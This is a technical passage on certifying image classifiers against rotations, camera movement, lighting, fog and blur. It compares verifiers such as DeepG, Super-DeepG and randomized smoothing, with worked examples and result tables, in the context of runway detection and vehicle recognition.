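The perturbation set consists of the images g_x(κ) for all κ in B. If κ is a single rotation angle, these images form a curve in the 3,072-dimensional space of small colour images. Two parameters, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift, give a surface. Both are extremely thin because κ determines every pixel. A norm ball large enough to contain the curve lets every pixel vary independently, so a proof for the ball must also cover images that are not rotations of x, and these make up almost all of the ball.

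Computing g_x(κ) takes two operations. For each pixel position (i, j) in the new image, the inverse transformation finds the point in the original from which that pixel comes. This point usually falls between pixel centres, so bilinear interpolation blends the four nearest pixels, giving the closer ones more weight:

$$p_{i,j}(\kappa) = I_x\big(T_\kappa^{-1}(i,j)\big).$$

Rotating a 32×32-pixel image by 10° gives each corner pixel a value from nearly four pixels away. As the angle grows, light and dark areas pass across each pixel, so its value rises and falls along an irregular curve. Verification requires bounds on that curve.

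### How DeepG bounds a moving image

Early tools bounded every sine, cosine and interpolation separately, and the errors accumulated. DeepG, which Balunović and others introduced in 2019, treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function and bounds it with one straight line below and another above. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) divides the method into three steps, which can be illustrated with a single pixel.

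Suppose a dark stripe one pixel wide, with value 0.2, separates ground of value 0.8 from ground of value 0.6. The image shifts sideways by κ pixels, where κ is between 0 and 2. A pixel that starts on the lighter ground falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 at κ = 1, when the stripe covers it, and then rises to 0.6 at κ = 2.

1. DeepG samples the parameter and fits a line to the samples. At κ = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the pixel has values 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. The line with the smallest average gap that stays at or below all four points is 0.55 − 0.1κ. It is not yet a valid bound, because at κ = 1 the line is at 0.45 and the pixel at 0.2. None of the samples hit the stripe.
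2. DeepG limits how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change. The pixel's value changes by at most 0.6 per pixel of shift and the line by 0.1, so 0.7 is a safe Lipschitz constant for the gap.
3. DeepG cuts the range into pieces and measures the gap in the middle of each. With four pieces, the smallest of these gaps is −0.125. Elsewhere in the piece, at most 0.25 from the middle, the gap can be lower by at most 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. It is therefore never below −0.3, and lowering the line by 0.3 gives 0.25 − 0.1κ, which is a sound lower bound.

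A correction of 0.25 would have been enough. With eight pieces the correction falls to 0.275, and DeepG keeps splitting the piece with the lowest estimate until the correction is within a chosen tolerance of the exact value.

After doing the same for the upper line and for every other pixel, DeepG passes all the lines to a verifier that uses linear bounds. Because every line depends on the same κ, the verifier cannot combine the darkest value of one pixel with the brightest value of its neighbour if the two occur at different angles. The lines still enclose more than the true curve, so a failed proof does not mean that some rotation fools the network.

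Straight-line bounds are loose on a V-shaped curve. In the example, the lower bound at κ = 0 is 0.25, although the pixel's value is 0.8. Splitting the range at κ = 1 fixes this because each half of the curve is straight, so a line can match it exactly. Geometric verifiers therefore split the range and prove each part separately, and the certificate holds only if every proof succeeds.

The PWL method in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) can also follow a bend, because it uses the highest of several lines as the lower bound and the lowest of several as the upper bound. For the stripe, the higher of 0.8 − 0.6κ and 0.4κ − 0.2 matches the pixel exactly over the whole range. However, PWL needs a slower kind of solver (mixed-integer programming), which scales poorly to large networks.

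### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. They found DeepG precise but slow. Its first step calls a commercial optimiser for every pixel, and its third step cuts one piece at a time, so neither suits a graphics processor. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces both steps.

For the first step they proved that the best line always touches at least one sample. If it touched none, moving it closer would shrink every gap. With ten samples there are therefore only ten cases to consider, and in each a formula gives the best slope directly. Super-DeepG works out all the cases for all the pixels in parallel and keeps the best line for each pixel. For the third step it cuts the range into N equal pieces in one pass. The correction is at least as precise as DeepG's if

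$$N \ge \frac{L\,|B|}{2\varepsilon},$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant, |B| the width of the range and ε here the tolerance, not the radius of a ball. For the stripe, with a tolerance of 0.05, that means 14 pieces. The transformation then becomes an extra first layer of the network, with the angle as its input, and a standard linear-bound verifier handles the rest.

The table compares the two tools on identical networks and ranges. The times are per image.

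| Images and range | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy, DeepG | Certified accuracy, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 s | 0.71 s |

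With fewer samples per pixel, certifying the CIFAR-10 rotations takes 1.90 seconds and certified accuracy stays at 65%. Super-DeepG also certified 18% of TinyImageNet images for rotations of ±5°, at 3.73 seconds each, on a network that had no geometric training. DeepG and PWL do not scale to that network.

Each of these figures comes from 100 test images, so the true rate behind the 65% could be from about 55% to 74%. The speed-up of up to 526 times compares a graphics processor with a 20-core processor, and DeepG ran more slowly in these tests than in its original publication. Even so, cutting the time per image from 40 minutes to eight seconds makes it practical to certify a whole test set, though this is still far too slow for live video.

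Much of the precision comes from splitting the rotation range into smaller parts. With the 60° range split into 6° parts, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST images and PWL certified 91%. With 1° parts, Super-DeepG certified 98%, which is every image the network labels correctly. The TinyImageNet result needed 0.02° parts, or 500 proofs per image.

The best choice of tool also depends on how the network was trained. FGV, an older tool for graphics processors, uses plain intervals and compensates for their looseness by splitting the range very finely. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to suit it, FGV certified 63.2% of 10,000 images for rotations of ±10°, using 100,000 parts per image. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% with 1,600 parts in about the same time. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV never certified more than 23%, however finely it split the range.

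For small images and a single parameter, then, computing time is now the main limit on verifying a wide range. Each extra parameter multiplies that time. If each parameter's range is split into twenty parts, two parameters require 400 proofs, and the six needed to describe a camera's position and orientation require 64 million.

The scaling results also cover only small changes in distance. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so for a vehicle 1 km away, a ±1% change in scale corresponds to a change in distance of about 10 m.

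### Moving the camera

Rotating a picture within its frame is equivalent to rolling the camera about its line of sight. A camera in the field also turns from side to side (yaw), tilts up and down (pitch) and moves through space. In 2026, Durand and colleagues, from Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, used homographies to extend the method to these movements.

A homography converts one view of a flat surface into another view of the same surface. It multiplies the pixel coordinates (u, v, 1) by a 3 × 3 matrix and then divides by the third number in the result. The division makes distant parts of the surface smaller, which the simpler transformations above cannot do. For a camera that turns by R and moves by t, the matrix is

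$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1},$$

where K contains the focal length and image centre, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to it. If the camera turns without moving, t is zero and the surface drops out of the formula. Proofs about yaw and pitch therefore apply to scenes of any shape, including a tank in a wood. Once the camera moves, the formula is exact only for a flat surface that nothing else hides, such as a road sign or a runway.

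Durand and colleagues derived Lipschitz constants for these movements and then used the same sampling, fitting and shifting procedure, with piecewise-linear bounds. Because of the division, a pixel's value can jump at the angle where the divisor reaches zero. For yaw, this happens only between 72° and 90°, well outside the ranges they tested.

They applied the method to 100 images from each of three data sets, using networks from the verification competition. Angles ranged from 0° to 5° and movements from 0 to 1 m.

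| Camera movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Certification works best for roll and sideways movement on the two object data sets. Under the method's assumptions, both reduce to plain rotations and shears, which often appear in training. The range of movement matters as much as the type. On MNIST, the share of images certified for yaw falls from 76% at 1° to 57% at 3°, 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°.

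Durand and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the networks are fragile. That may be true, but loose bounds could also explain part of the drop. Super-DeepG certified 98% of MNIST images over a rotation range twelve times as wide as the roll range here, after splitting that range into 60 parts, though the comparison is inexact because the networks differ. Durand and colleagues themselves name splitting as the usual remedy for large ranges.

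The same caution applies to the traffic-sign results. The verifier timed out on 178 cases, and these networks come from the competition benchmark on which no tool proved any norm-ball property either.

The team's own case study is closer to a field system. A network judges from landing-approach images whether the runway is visible, which helps the pilot decide whether to continue or go around. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. The method certified 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft flying at 70 m/s covers 10 cm in about 1.4 milliseconds, so certifying one image gives little assurance about the next frame of video.

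The angles also depend on an assumed focal length. For the three standard data sets, the team chose one that gave plausible-looking changes. With a different focal length, the same change in pixels would correspond to a different number of degrees.

Turning a camera brings in parts of the scene that were outside the original frame, and the method has to fill them in, which is known as padding. For yaw up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, the method certified 34% of images with black padding and 42% with padding that repeated or mirrored the edge of the image. At 5°, it certified between 7% and 9% with every type of padding. A certificate therefore covers the movement together with one guess about what lies beyond the frame. If the target occupies a small part of a larger image, a tester can avoid most of the guesswork by taking the missing pixels from the larger image.

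### Smoothing over angles and positions

Randomized smoothing can cover large ranges with less computation. The system can apply random rotations or scalings to the image before the vote, instead of adding noise to the pixels. *TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, derives certificates from this method.

Rotation needs extra care because two 5° rotations do not give exactly the same pixels as one 10° rotation. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixels again. TSS handles this by certifying a set of closely spaced angles and bounding how much the image can change between them.

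| Images and range | Certified accuracy with TSS | Certified accuracy with DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | – |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4% | – |

Scaling by ±30% covers a useful range of distances, from about 770 m to 1,430 m for a vehicle 1 km away. It only approximates a real change in distance, because a camera that moves closer records detail that enlarging a picture cannot add.

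As with pixel noise, the certificates are statistical and cover only the majority vote, which can be less accurate than the network on its own. Under the strongest attack tested on ImageNet scaling, an undefended network labelled 49.8% of images correctly, compared with 36.4% for the smoothed one. Smoothing therefore lowered measured accuracy by 13.4 percentage points in exchange for a proof that covers 26.4% of images. For CIFAR-10 rotations, smoothing provided proofs and also raised accuracy under attack from 65.4% to 76.4%.

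Smoothing also produced the first certificates for general camera movement. Hanjiang Hu and others used a dense point cloud, a three-dimensional scan made of millions of coloured points, to generate the view from any nearby camera position, then took a vote over views from random positions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Rendering* that this method requires a detailed scan of the scene and certifies only small movements. A later version by Hu and others is more efficient, but Ji and colleagues say it still covers only small movements.

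MetaRoom, a benchmark from the same group used in the verification competition, shows how small such ranges can get. It contains 32-by-56-pixel images of indoor scenes, with 20 possible labels. The camera moves along one axis or turns about another, by amounts such as 0.00001 m and 0.00025°. In Ladner and colleagues' results for 2026, the three best tools each proved 93 of the 100 cases and refuted six.

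A distance of 0.00001 m is a hundredth of a millimetre. If the camera has a 60° field of view, each pixel spans about 1.1°, so a turn of 0.00025° shifts the picture by about a four-thousandth of a pixel. Covering a single degree would take 2,000 ranges of ±0.00025°.

MetaRoom also gives each tool only the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement. This discards the link between pixels that DeepG preserves, so the six counterexamples may be combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces. The near-perfect score is good evidence about the tools but very little evidence about cameras that move by useful amounts.

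### Vehicles in three dimensions

All the methods above that start from a photograph rearrange the pixels already in it, but a vehicle seen from a new direction shows surfaces that the photograph does not contain. Suppose a drone hovers 1 km in front of a vehicle that is 3 m wide and 7 m long, then flies 100 m sideways. Its view turns by 5.7°, and the side of the vehicle, which was edge-on before, now takes up about 0.7 m of the apparent width, or nearly a fifth. No rotation, scaling or homography of the first picture can supply the markings, stowed equipment or damage on that side.

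Two further effects violate the flat-surface assumption. When the camera moves, nearby parts of a scene shift more than distant ones (parallax), and parts of the vehicle hide other parts, as when a gun barrel crosses in front of the hull. A proof that covers these effects needs a 3D model of the scene.

Ji and colleagues supply one. They represent a scene either as a neural radiance field, a network trained to give the colour and density at any point in space, or as Gaussian splats, a large set of coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software can build both from ordinary photographs. For a range of camera positions, their method passes linear bounds through every step of the rendering program to get an upper and a lower bound for each pixel. A standard verifier then carries these bounds through the recognition network.

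*Abstract Rendering: Computing All that is Seen* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, for splats alone. For a toy bulldozer and a camera that shifts 10 cm sideways, this version computes one dark and one bright picture, and every possible view lies between the two.

The difficult step is deciding which blobs hide which. A renderer normally sorts the blobs by depth and blends their colours from front to back. If the camera position is uncertain, many orders are possible, and a naive bound lets several blobs be in front at once, so the upper bound drifts towards white. The replacement formula needs no sorting. Let blob i have colour c_i, opacity a_i at the pixel and depth d_i. The pixel's colour is then

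$$\sum_i c_i\,a_i \prod_{j \ne i} \big(1 - a_j\,\mathbb{1}[d_j < d_i]\big),$$

where the bracket equals 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. The result is identical to sorting and blending, but each pair of blobs now enters separately, which keeps the bounds much tighter.

The method handles scenes with up to a million blobs, and its bounds are up to 3% wider than the spread found by sampling. Ji and colleagues applied it to an image classifier, an object detector and a network that estimates position. In one example, a camera makes a full circle around an aeroplane, and the method identifies the parts of the circle where the classifier is guaranteed to be right. This is the closest existing approach to what a target-recognition network needs, and it covers parallax and self-occlusion, at least within the scene model.

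The guarantee applies only to the model of the aeroplane. Surfaces missing from the original photographs are missing or wrong in the model. Ji and colleagues also give each blob one fixed colour for simplicity, so the model cannot show a windscreen or wet armour glinting only from some angles. The proof also covers only one particular object in one place, and an opponent's vehicle is unlikely to be available for a careful scan.

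Building the model can also introduce errors, because reconstruction depends on knowing where the camera was for each photograph. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested five recent networks that estimate camera positions from a set of photographs. Turning three photographs in each set sideways lowered the accuracy of all five. This can easily happen in practice, because phones store a photograph's orientation in a tag that most of the official software for these networks ignores. A certificate computed on a distorted model would still be mathematically valid for that model.

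Moving parts are a separate difficulty. A tank's turret turns independently of its hull, so no single transformation describes both. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides an image into parts, uses DeepG to bound each part under its own movement, and combines the results while tracking which part covers which. Its closest equivalent to a turret is a simulated two-jointed arm. The upper section rotates about a fixed point, and the lower section rotates about the end of the upper one, so the lower section's position depends on both angles. Computing the bounds took 26 seconds for images of 100 by 100 pixels.

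From directly overhead, a turning turret also looks like a flat shape rotating about a point, so the method should transfer fairly well. From the side, a turning turret exposes new surfaces, so the problem of missing pixels returns. The method also needs a picture that someone has already divided into known parts. Estornell and colleagues say that using it outside simulation would require further guarantees about how well the simulation matches reality.

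Even with a perfect scene model, the proofs cover only the neighbourhood of particular images or camera positions. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that this limit applies to all current verification for learned object detectors and position estimators. There is no known way to prove that a network recognises a tank from every direction, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of tanks.

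### How networks do at unusual angles

Outside the certified ranges, the only evidence comes from experiments. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) reported that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) cites that work and a 2023 study by Abbas and Deny on the progress and limitations of deep networks on unusual poses.

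Networks have improved a great deal since 2019, but viewpoint still affects them, as the radar results described earlier show. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested large general-purpose vision models on everyday objects. Given reference views of each object, the models had to pick out the correct regions in views from other directions. Accuracy typically fell as the new view moved away from the reference views. Some models, including DINOv3 and CLIP, were less affected than others, while two recent ones, SigLIP2 and TIPS, degraded substantially at extreme angles. Some of the measured drop comes from the data rather than the models, because the reference labels for beds were poor and probably lowered every model's score on them.

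Average performance is also a poor guide to performance on any one object. DINOv3 was generally the best model in the 2025 test, but at the most extreme angles it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. Both are thin, open structures whose outlines change greatly with viewing angle, as are radar masts and towed guns. A network's performance on trucks seen from unusual angles is therefore weak evidence of its performance on towed guns, and a tester would need to vary the viewpoint separately for each type of target.

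## Light, fog and rain: semantic verification

A parked vehicle looks different to a fixed camera at noon, at dusk and in fog. Semantic verification handles such changes the way geometric verification handles a rotation. It expresses the change as a function of a few numbers, places that function in front of the network, and proves that the label stays the same for every value of those numbers within a range.

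The proof applies to real conditions only to the extent that the function models them accurately. Exposure has an exact formula and fog has a good approximate one, but nobody can write down a formula for snow settling on a hull.

### Brightness and contrast

The simplest function multiplies every pixel value by the same number a and then adds the same number b:

$$x' = ax + b.$$

The factor a sets the contrast and b the brightness. A 20% drop in exposure corresponds to a = 0.8 and b = 0, yet it moves a typical photograph far outside any certified norm ball. To cover every smaller drop as well, the verifier checks all values of a from 0.8 to 1.

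A camera cannot record values below 0 or above 1, so an accurate model also clips the result to that range. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) wrote the clipping as part of a network, using ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which equals 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is above 1. Brightness and contrast therefore become one extra layer with a and b as its inputs, and an ordinary norm-ball verifier can handle the extended network. Their tool, Semantify-NN, has similar layers for hue, saturation and lightness.

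A tester could skip the extra layer, work out how much each pixel changes, and verify a norm ball of that size. The table shows how much this weakens the guarantee by comparing the average change in lightness that each method could certify, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Network | Norm ball | Extra layer | Extra layer, range split into parts | Smallest harmful change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
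| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.00043 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00096 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| German traffic signs, fully connected | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

On the first network, the change certified with the extra layer is about 100 times larger than with the norm ball, and splitting the range makes it more than 500 times larger. These results are close to the best possible, since a search found harmful changes only slightly larger than the certified ones. However, Mohapatra and colleagues tested each of 200 images against one randomly chosen wrong label, so the certified change against all wrong labels would be smaller. The CIFAR-10 networks were also only 60% to 70% accurate.

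### Voting over random lighting

Larger networks need randomized smoothing. For brightness, *TSS* adds the same random number to every pixel in a copy of the image, instead of separate noise to each pixel. Two successive brightness shifts add up to a single shift, so the usual formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) still applies, but R is now a change in brightness. With σ = 0.4 and a vote of p = 0.9, R is 0.51. In a 224-by-224 colour image, a uniform shift of that size has an L2 length of about 199, while pixel noise with the same σ and p would certify an L2 length of 0.51.

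The table gives results for 500 ImageNet photographs. The undefended network labels 74.4% of them correctly when they are unaltered.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Undefended network under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, b up to ±0.4 | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, each up to ±40% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 8.2% |
| Smaller ranges of blur, sideways shift, brightness and contrast together | 32.8% | 4.0% |

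The brightness certificate costs little accuracy, because the smoothed network still labels 72.2% of unaltered images correctly. Blur is harder. An image can become blurrier but never sharper than the original, so the method draws the random amounts of blur from an exponential distribution, which has no negative values. If μ is the mean of that distribution, the certified limit on the squared blur radius is

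$$\mu \ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

A radius of 6 pixels, or a squared radius of 36, requires a vote of at least 98.6% when μ = 10. When μ = 5, it requires 99.96%, and *TSS* reports a certified accuracy of zero. Raising μ to 20 lowers the required vote but blurs the copies so much that certified accuracy falls to 48.4%.

These brightness certificates leave out clipping. If b is 0.4, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1.1 in the model. In a real overexposed image, that pixel and all brighter ones have the value 1, so any detail among them disappears. The certificate doesn't cover this overexposed image. It holds for real images only as long as no pixel reaches black or white.

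### Fog as a line segment

Fog weakens the light from a target and adds scattered daylight. The standard model for a pixel of value x is

$$x' = t\,x + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d},$$

where A is the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. The number t is the share of the target's light that reaches the camera. With x = 0.2, A = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the pixel becomes 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34. It has moved by 0.14, more than four times the usual L∞ radius of 8/255.

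Even so, t = 0.8 is only a light haze for a vehicle 1 km away, corresponding to a visibility of about 13 km. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light is left, and fog as visibility below 1 km. Fog would therefore reduce t to 0.05 or less for the same vehicle.

If everything in the picture is about equally far away, every pixel has the same t, and the image moves in a straight line towards a uniform grey of value A as the fog thickens. Linear bounds describe this line exactly, so the fog layer adds no error of its own.

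The two-number network from the first section illustrates the gain. For the image (0.6, 0.4) and A = 0.9, the foggy image is (0.9 − 0.3t, 0.9 − 0.5t). Putting these values into the network gives a margin of

$$m = 0.2t + (1.3 - 0.8t) - 0.2 = 1.1 - 0.6t.$$

The margin is positive for every t from 0 to 1, so the label is certified for fog of any density. Fog changes the second value by up to 0.5, although the same network is not robust in a norm ball of radius just over 0.25.

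This certificate also covers images with nothing left to recognise. At t = 0 the image is plain grey, and the margin is at its highest, 1.1. Every other scene becomes the same grey image at t = 0, so no network can be certified over the full range of t for images of two different classes. An L∞ ball of radius 0.5 has the same flaw. A tester has to decide how thick the fog can get before a target is unrecognisable, and stop the range there.

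Fog at a single distance is also a special case of brightness and contrast change, with a = t and b = A(1 − t). The TSS certificate for changes of up to ±40% therefore covers such fog down to t = 0.6, whatever the value of A. Clipping doesn't matter because the fog formula keeps values between 0 and 1. At t = 0.6, visibility is about 590 m if the target is 100 m away, which is real fog, and 5.9 km if the target is 1 km away.

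The assumption of a single distance suits a drone looking straight down better than a camera on the ground. If distances vary but are known, the problem is only slightly harder. If a vehicle is 1 km away and the trees behind it are 2 km away, t applies to the vehicle and t² to the trees. For t between 0.8 and 1, t² lies between the lines 1.8t − 0.81 and 1.8t − 0.8, which are only 0.01 apart. For a dark tree pixel of 0.2, this gap adds an uncertainty of 0.007, less than two camera levels.

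### Unknown depth and patchy fog

An error in the overall distance matters little because β and d appear only as a product, so the tester can widen the range of t to cover it. Verification is harder when the relative depths in the picture are unknown or the fog is patchy, because in the worst case every pixel then has its own t.

The line segment becomes a box, in which each pixel varies independently. With t between 0.8 and 1, a hull pixel with value 0.2 can take any value from 0.2 to 0.34. So the box, like a norm ball, contains images that the real change cannot produce, such as a hull with sharp stripes 36 camera levels brighter than the paint. For these pixels, the box is as wide as an L∞ ball of radius about 18/255, more than twice the usual radius.

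A compromise is to let the density vary only between larger areas. A four-by-four grid has 16 densities, and even splitting each range in two would require 65,536 proofs.

Sampling avoids this growth but gives up the guarantee for every value. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that label each pixel of an image and are too large for existing deterministic verifiers. It represents a change as a few fixed images added to the original, each multiplied by an unknown number within known limits. Fog of a single density can take this form when everything in the scene is at the same known distance, with A − x as the fixed image and 1 − t as its multiplier.

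Their guarantee relies on conformal inference, a method that turns a sample of scores into a limit for future scores. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 random fog densities, measures how far each one disturbs the network's output, and records the largest disturbance. The tester can then be more than 99.99% confident that at least 99.9% of further random densities will disturb the output by less than that amount.

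Up to 0.1% of densities may still exceed the limit, and the result holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. This guarantee is reasonable for weather, which no opponent controls, if the tester has good data on local fog. It is poorly suited to smoke, because an opponent can choose when and where to release it.

### Changes without a usable formula

Unlike brightness shifts, many image changes do not combine into a single, larger change of the same kind. Zoom blur is the streaking that appears when a lens zooms during an exposure, and applying it twice does not produce a stronger zoom blur.

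Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle such changes by training a second network to imitate them. This surrogate encodes the image and the strength of the change separately, adds the two codes together, and decodes the sum into an altered image. The method then adds random noise in two places: to the strength of the change, with standard deviation σ₁, and to the summed code, with standard deviation σ₂. The certified range is

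$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M}, \qquad M = \max\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{r^2}{\sigma_2^2}},$$

where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels and r measures how far the change departs from simple addition. If r is zero, M is 1/σ₁ and the ordinary smoothing formula returns. If σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.25 and r = 1, M rises from 2 to about 4.5, and the certified range shrinks by more than half.

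On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. The methods that Hao and colleagues compared with theirs could not certify any of these. The defocus figure could not be much higher, because the smoothed network classified only 25.5% of images correctly under attack.

The certificate applies to the surrogate's pictures, and a further theorem extends it to the real change. If the surrogate's error is always below ε, the range shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − Kε, where K depends on the surrogate. The reported accuracies include this correction. But the theorem assumes this limit on the error, and measuring the error on sample images can suggest the limit but not prove it. For pixelation, a tester can compare the surrogate with the program that pixelates the images, but there is no such program for weather.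 Hao and colleagues use snow as an illustration but report no certified accuracy for snow or fog.

### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Another approach learns the change from pairs of images, one ordinary and one altered. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator that takes an image and a short list of numbers z and draws an altered version. Different values of z might produce fog, blur or a mixture. The perturbation set is everything the generator can draw from image x while z stays within a chosen radius:

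$$S(x) = \{\,g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \delta\,\}.$$

A norm ball in z can therefore represent a large, complicated change in the pixels. Standard methods then apply, including randomized smoothing with noise added to z.

The set is useful only if it contains something close to each real altered image. Wong and Kolter proved that a generator of their type meets this condition if it is trained well enough. For a set of artificial corruptions on CIFAR-10, they measured an average error of 0.005 between a corrupted image and the nearest picture in the set. If that is a mean squared error per pixel value, the typical gap is about 0.07, or 18 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. In that case, a corrupted image can lie well outside the certified set even when the generator's version of it looks very similar.

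The second data set is closer to field conditions. It contains about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings, and the network must label the material at each pixel. Under the worst lighting that a search could find within the learned set, a network trained under one fixed lighting labeled 14.9% of pixels correctly. Training on all the real lightings raised this to 27.1%, and adversarial training on the learned set raised it to 35.4%. These are test results, not proofs, but they show that a network trained on photographs taken in varied light can still be vulnerable to a targeted search.

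Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the statistical guarantee with a deterministic one. They joined the generator to the classifier and verified the pair as one network with z as its input. The generator's last layer uses an S-shaped function to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and straight-line bounds fit such a curve badly. Their method therefore repeats three steps:

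1. It encloses the curve between simple bounds and tries to prove the property.
2. If the proof fails, it checks whether the apparent counterexample lies on the true curve. If so, the counterexample is real.
3. If not, it adds tighter bounds around that point and tries again.

For one pair of networks and artificial fog on CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified radius from 0.273 to 0.287. Linear bounds alone gave 0.219. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly labelled images were certified with another pair of networks, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

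| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The physical meaning of the radius δ depends on the generator and the image, so nobody can convert δ = 0.2 into a visibility in metres. The set is centred on the generator's average altered picture, not on the original, and may not contain the clear image. A radius of 0.5 is not large, because if z has two or more dimensions, a set of that radius contains less than 15% of the pictures the generator would produce at random.

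The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not match real weather. CIFAR-10 has no photographs of the same scene with and without fog, so the training pairs must come from a program that adds artificial fog. The generator learns to imitate that artificial fog, and the certificate applies to the imitation. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the generator and propose that people inspect both its images and any counterexamples. A counterexample can reveal a fault in the classifier or an unrealistic image from the generator, but a successful proof yields no counterexample to inspect.

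They also acknowledge that their classifiers are smaller than common architectures such as ResNet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, restates both limitations.

The annual verification competition has a benchmark from the same line of research, called "real-world distribution shifts". Its generator produces only sheared, or slanted, handwritten digits. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes it the same way as Ladner and colleagues do for 2026. Shearing has an exact formula, so the geometric tools described earlier can certify robustness to it directly. A good score on this benchmark therefore shows that a verifier can process a generator joined to a classifier, but provides no evidence about robustness to weather.

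### Whether norm-ball training helps in bad weather

If training networks to withstand small pixel changes also made them robust to weather, norm-ball certificates would have some indirect value in the field. Researchers usually test this on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two collections of images with artificial corruptions such as blur, fog, snow and frost at several severity levels.

Wong and Kolter compared several training methods on the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions. They trained their generator on twelve corruptions and held out three others. AugMix, in the fourth row, trains on random mixtures of simple image edits.

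| Training | Unaltered images | Twelve corruptions | Three other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Robust in an L∞ ball | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Robust in an L2 ball | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% |
| On the twelve corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Adversarial, on the learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% |

Norm-ball training helped by 4 to 7 percentage points on the twelve corruptions and by 12 to 15 on the other three, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 5 points. Training on the twelve corruptions themselves helped much more with those twelve, as expected, and also helped more with the three that were new to every network. Wong and Kolter caution that the methods have different goals and use different data.

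Results on sheared digits support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues found that norm-ball training raised accuracy from 71.6% to 79.5%, while training on generated shears raised it to 96.5%. Another network in their experiment was almost as accurate as the norm-ball one, at 78.7%, but they could certify only 37.0% of the images tested for it at δ = 0.1, compared with 73.8% for the norm-ball network. Networks with similar scores on a corruption test can therefore differ greatly in what can be proved about them.

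Certified robustness to one change in appearance also gives only weak protection against others. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, an undefended network labelled 18.3% of images correctly. A *TSS* network trained for blur, brightness, contrast and sideways shifts reached 21.9%. AugMix reached 25.7%, although its certified accuracy against those changes was zero.

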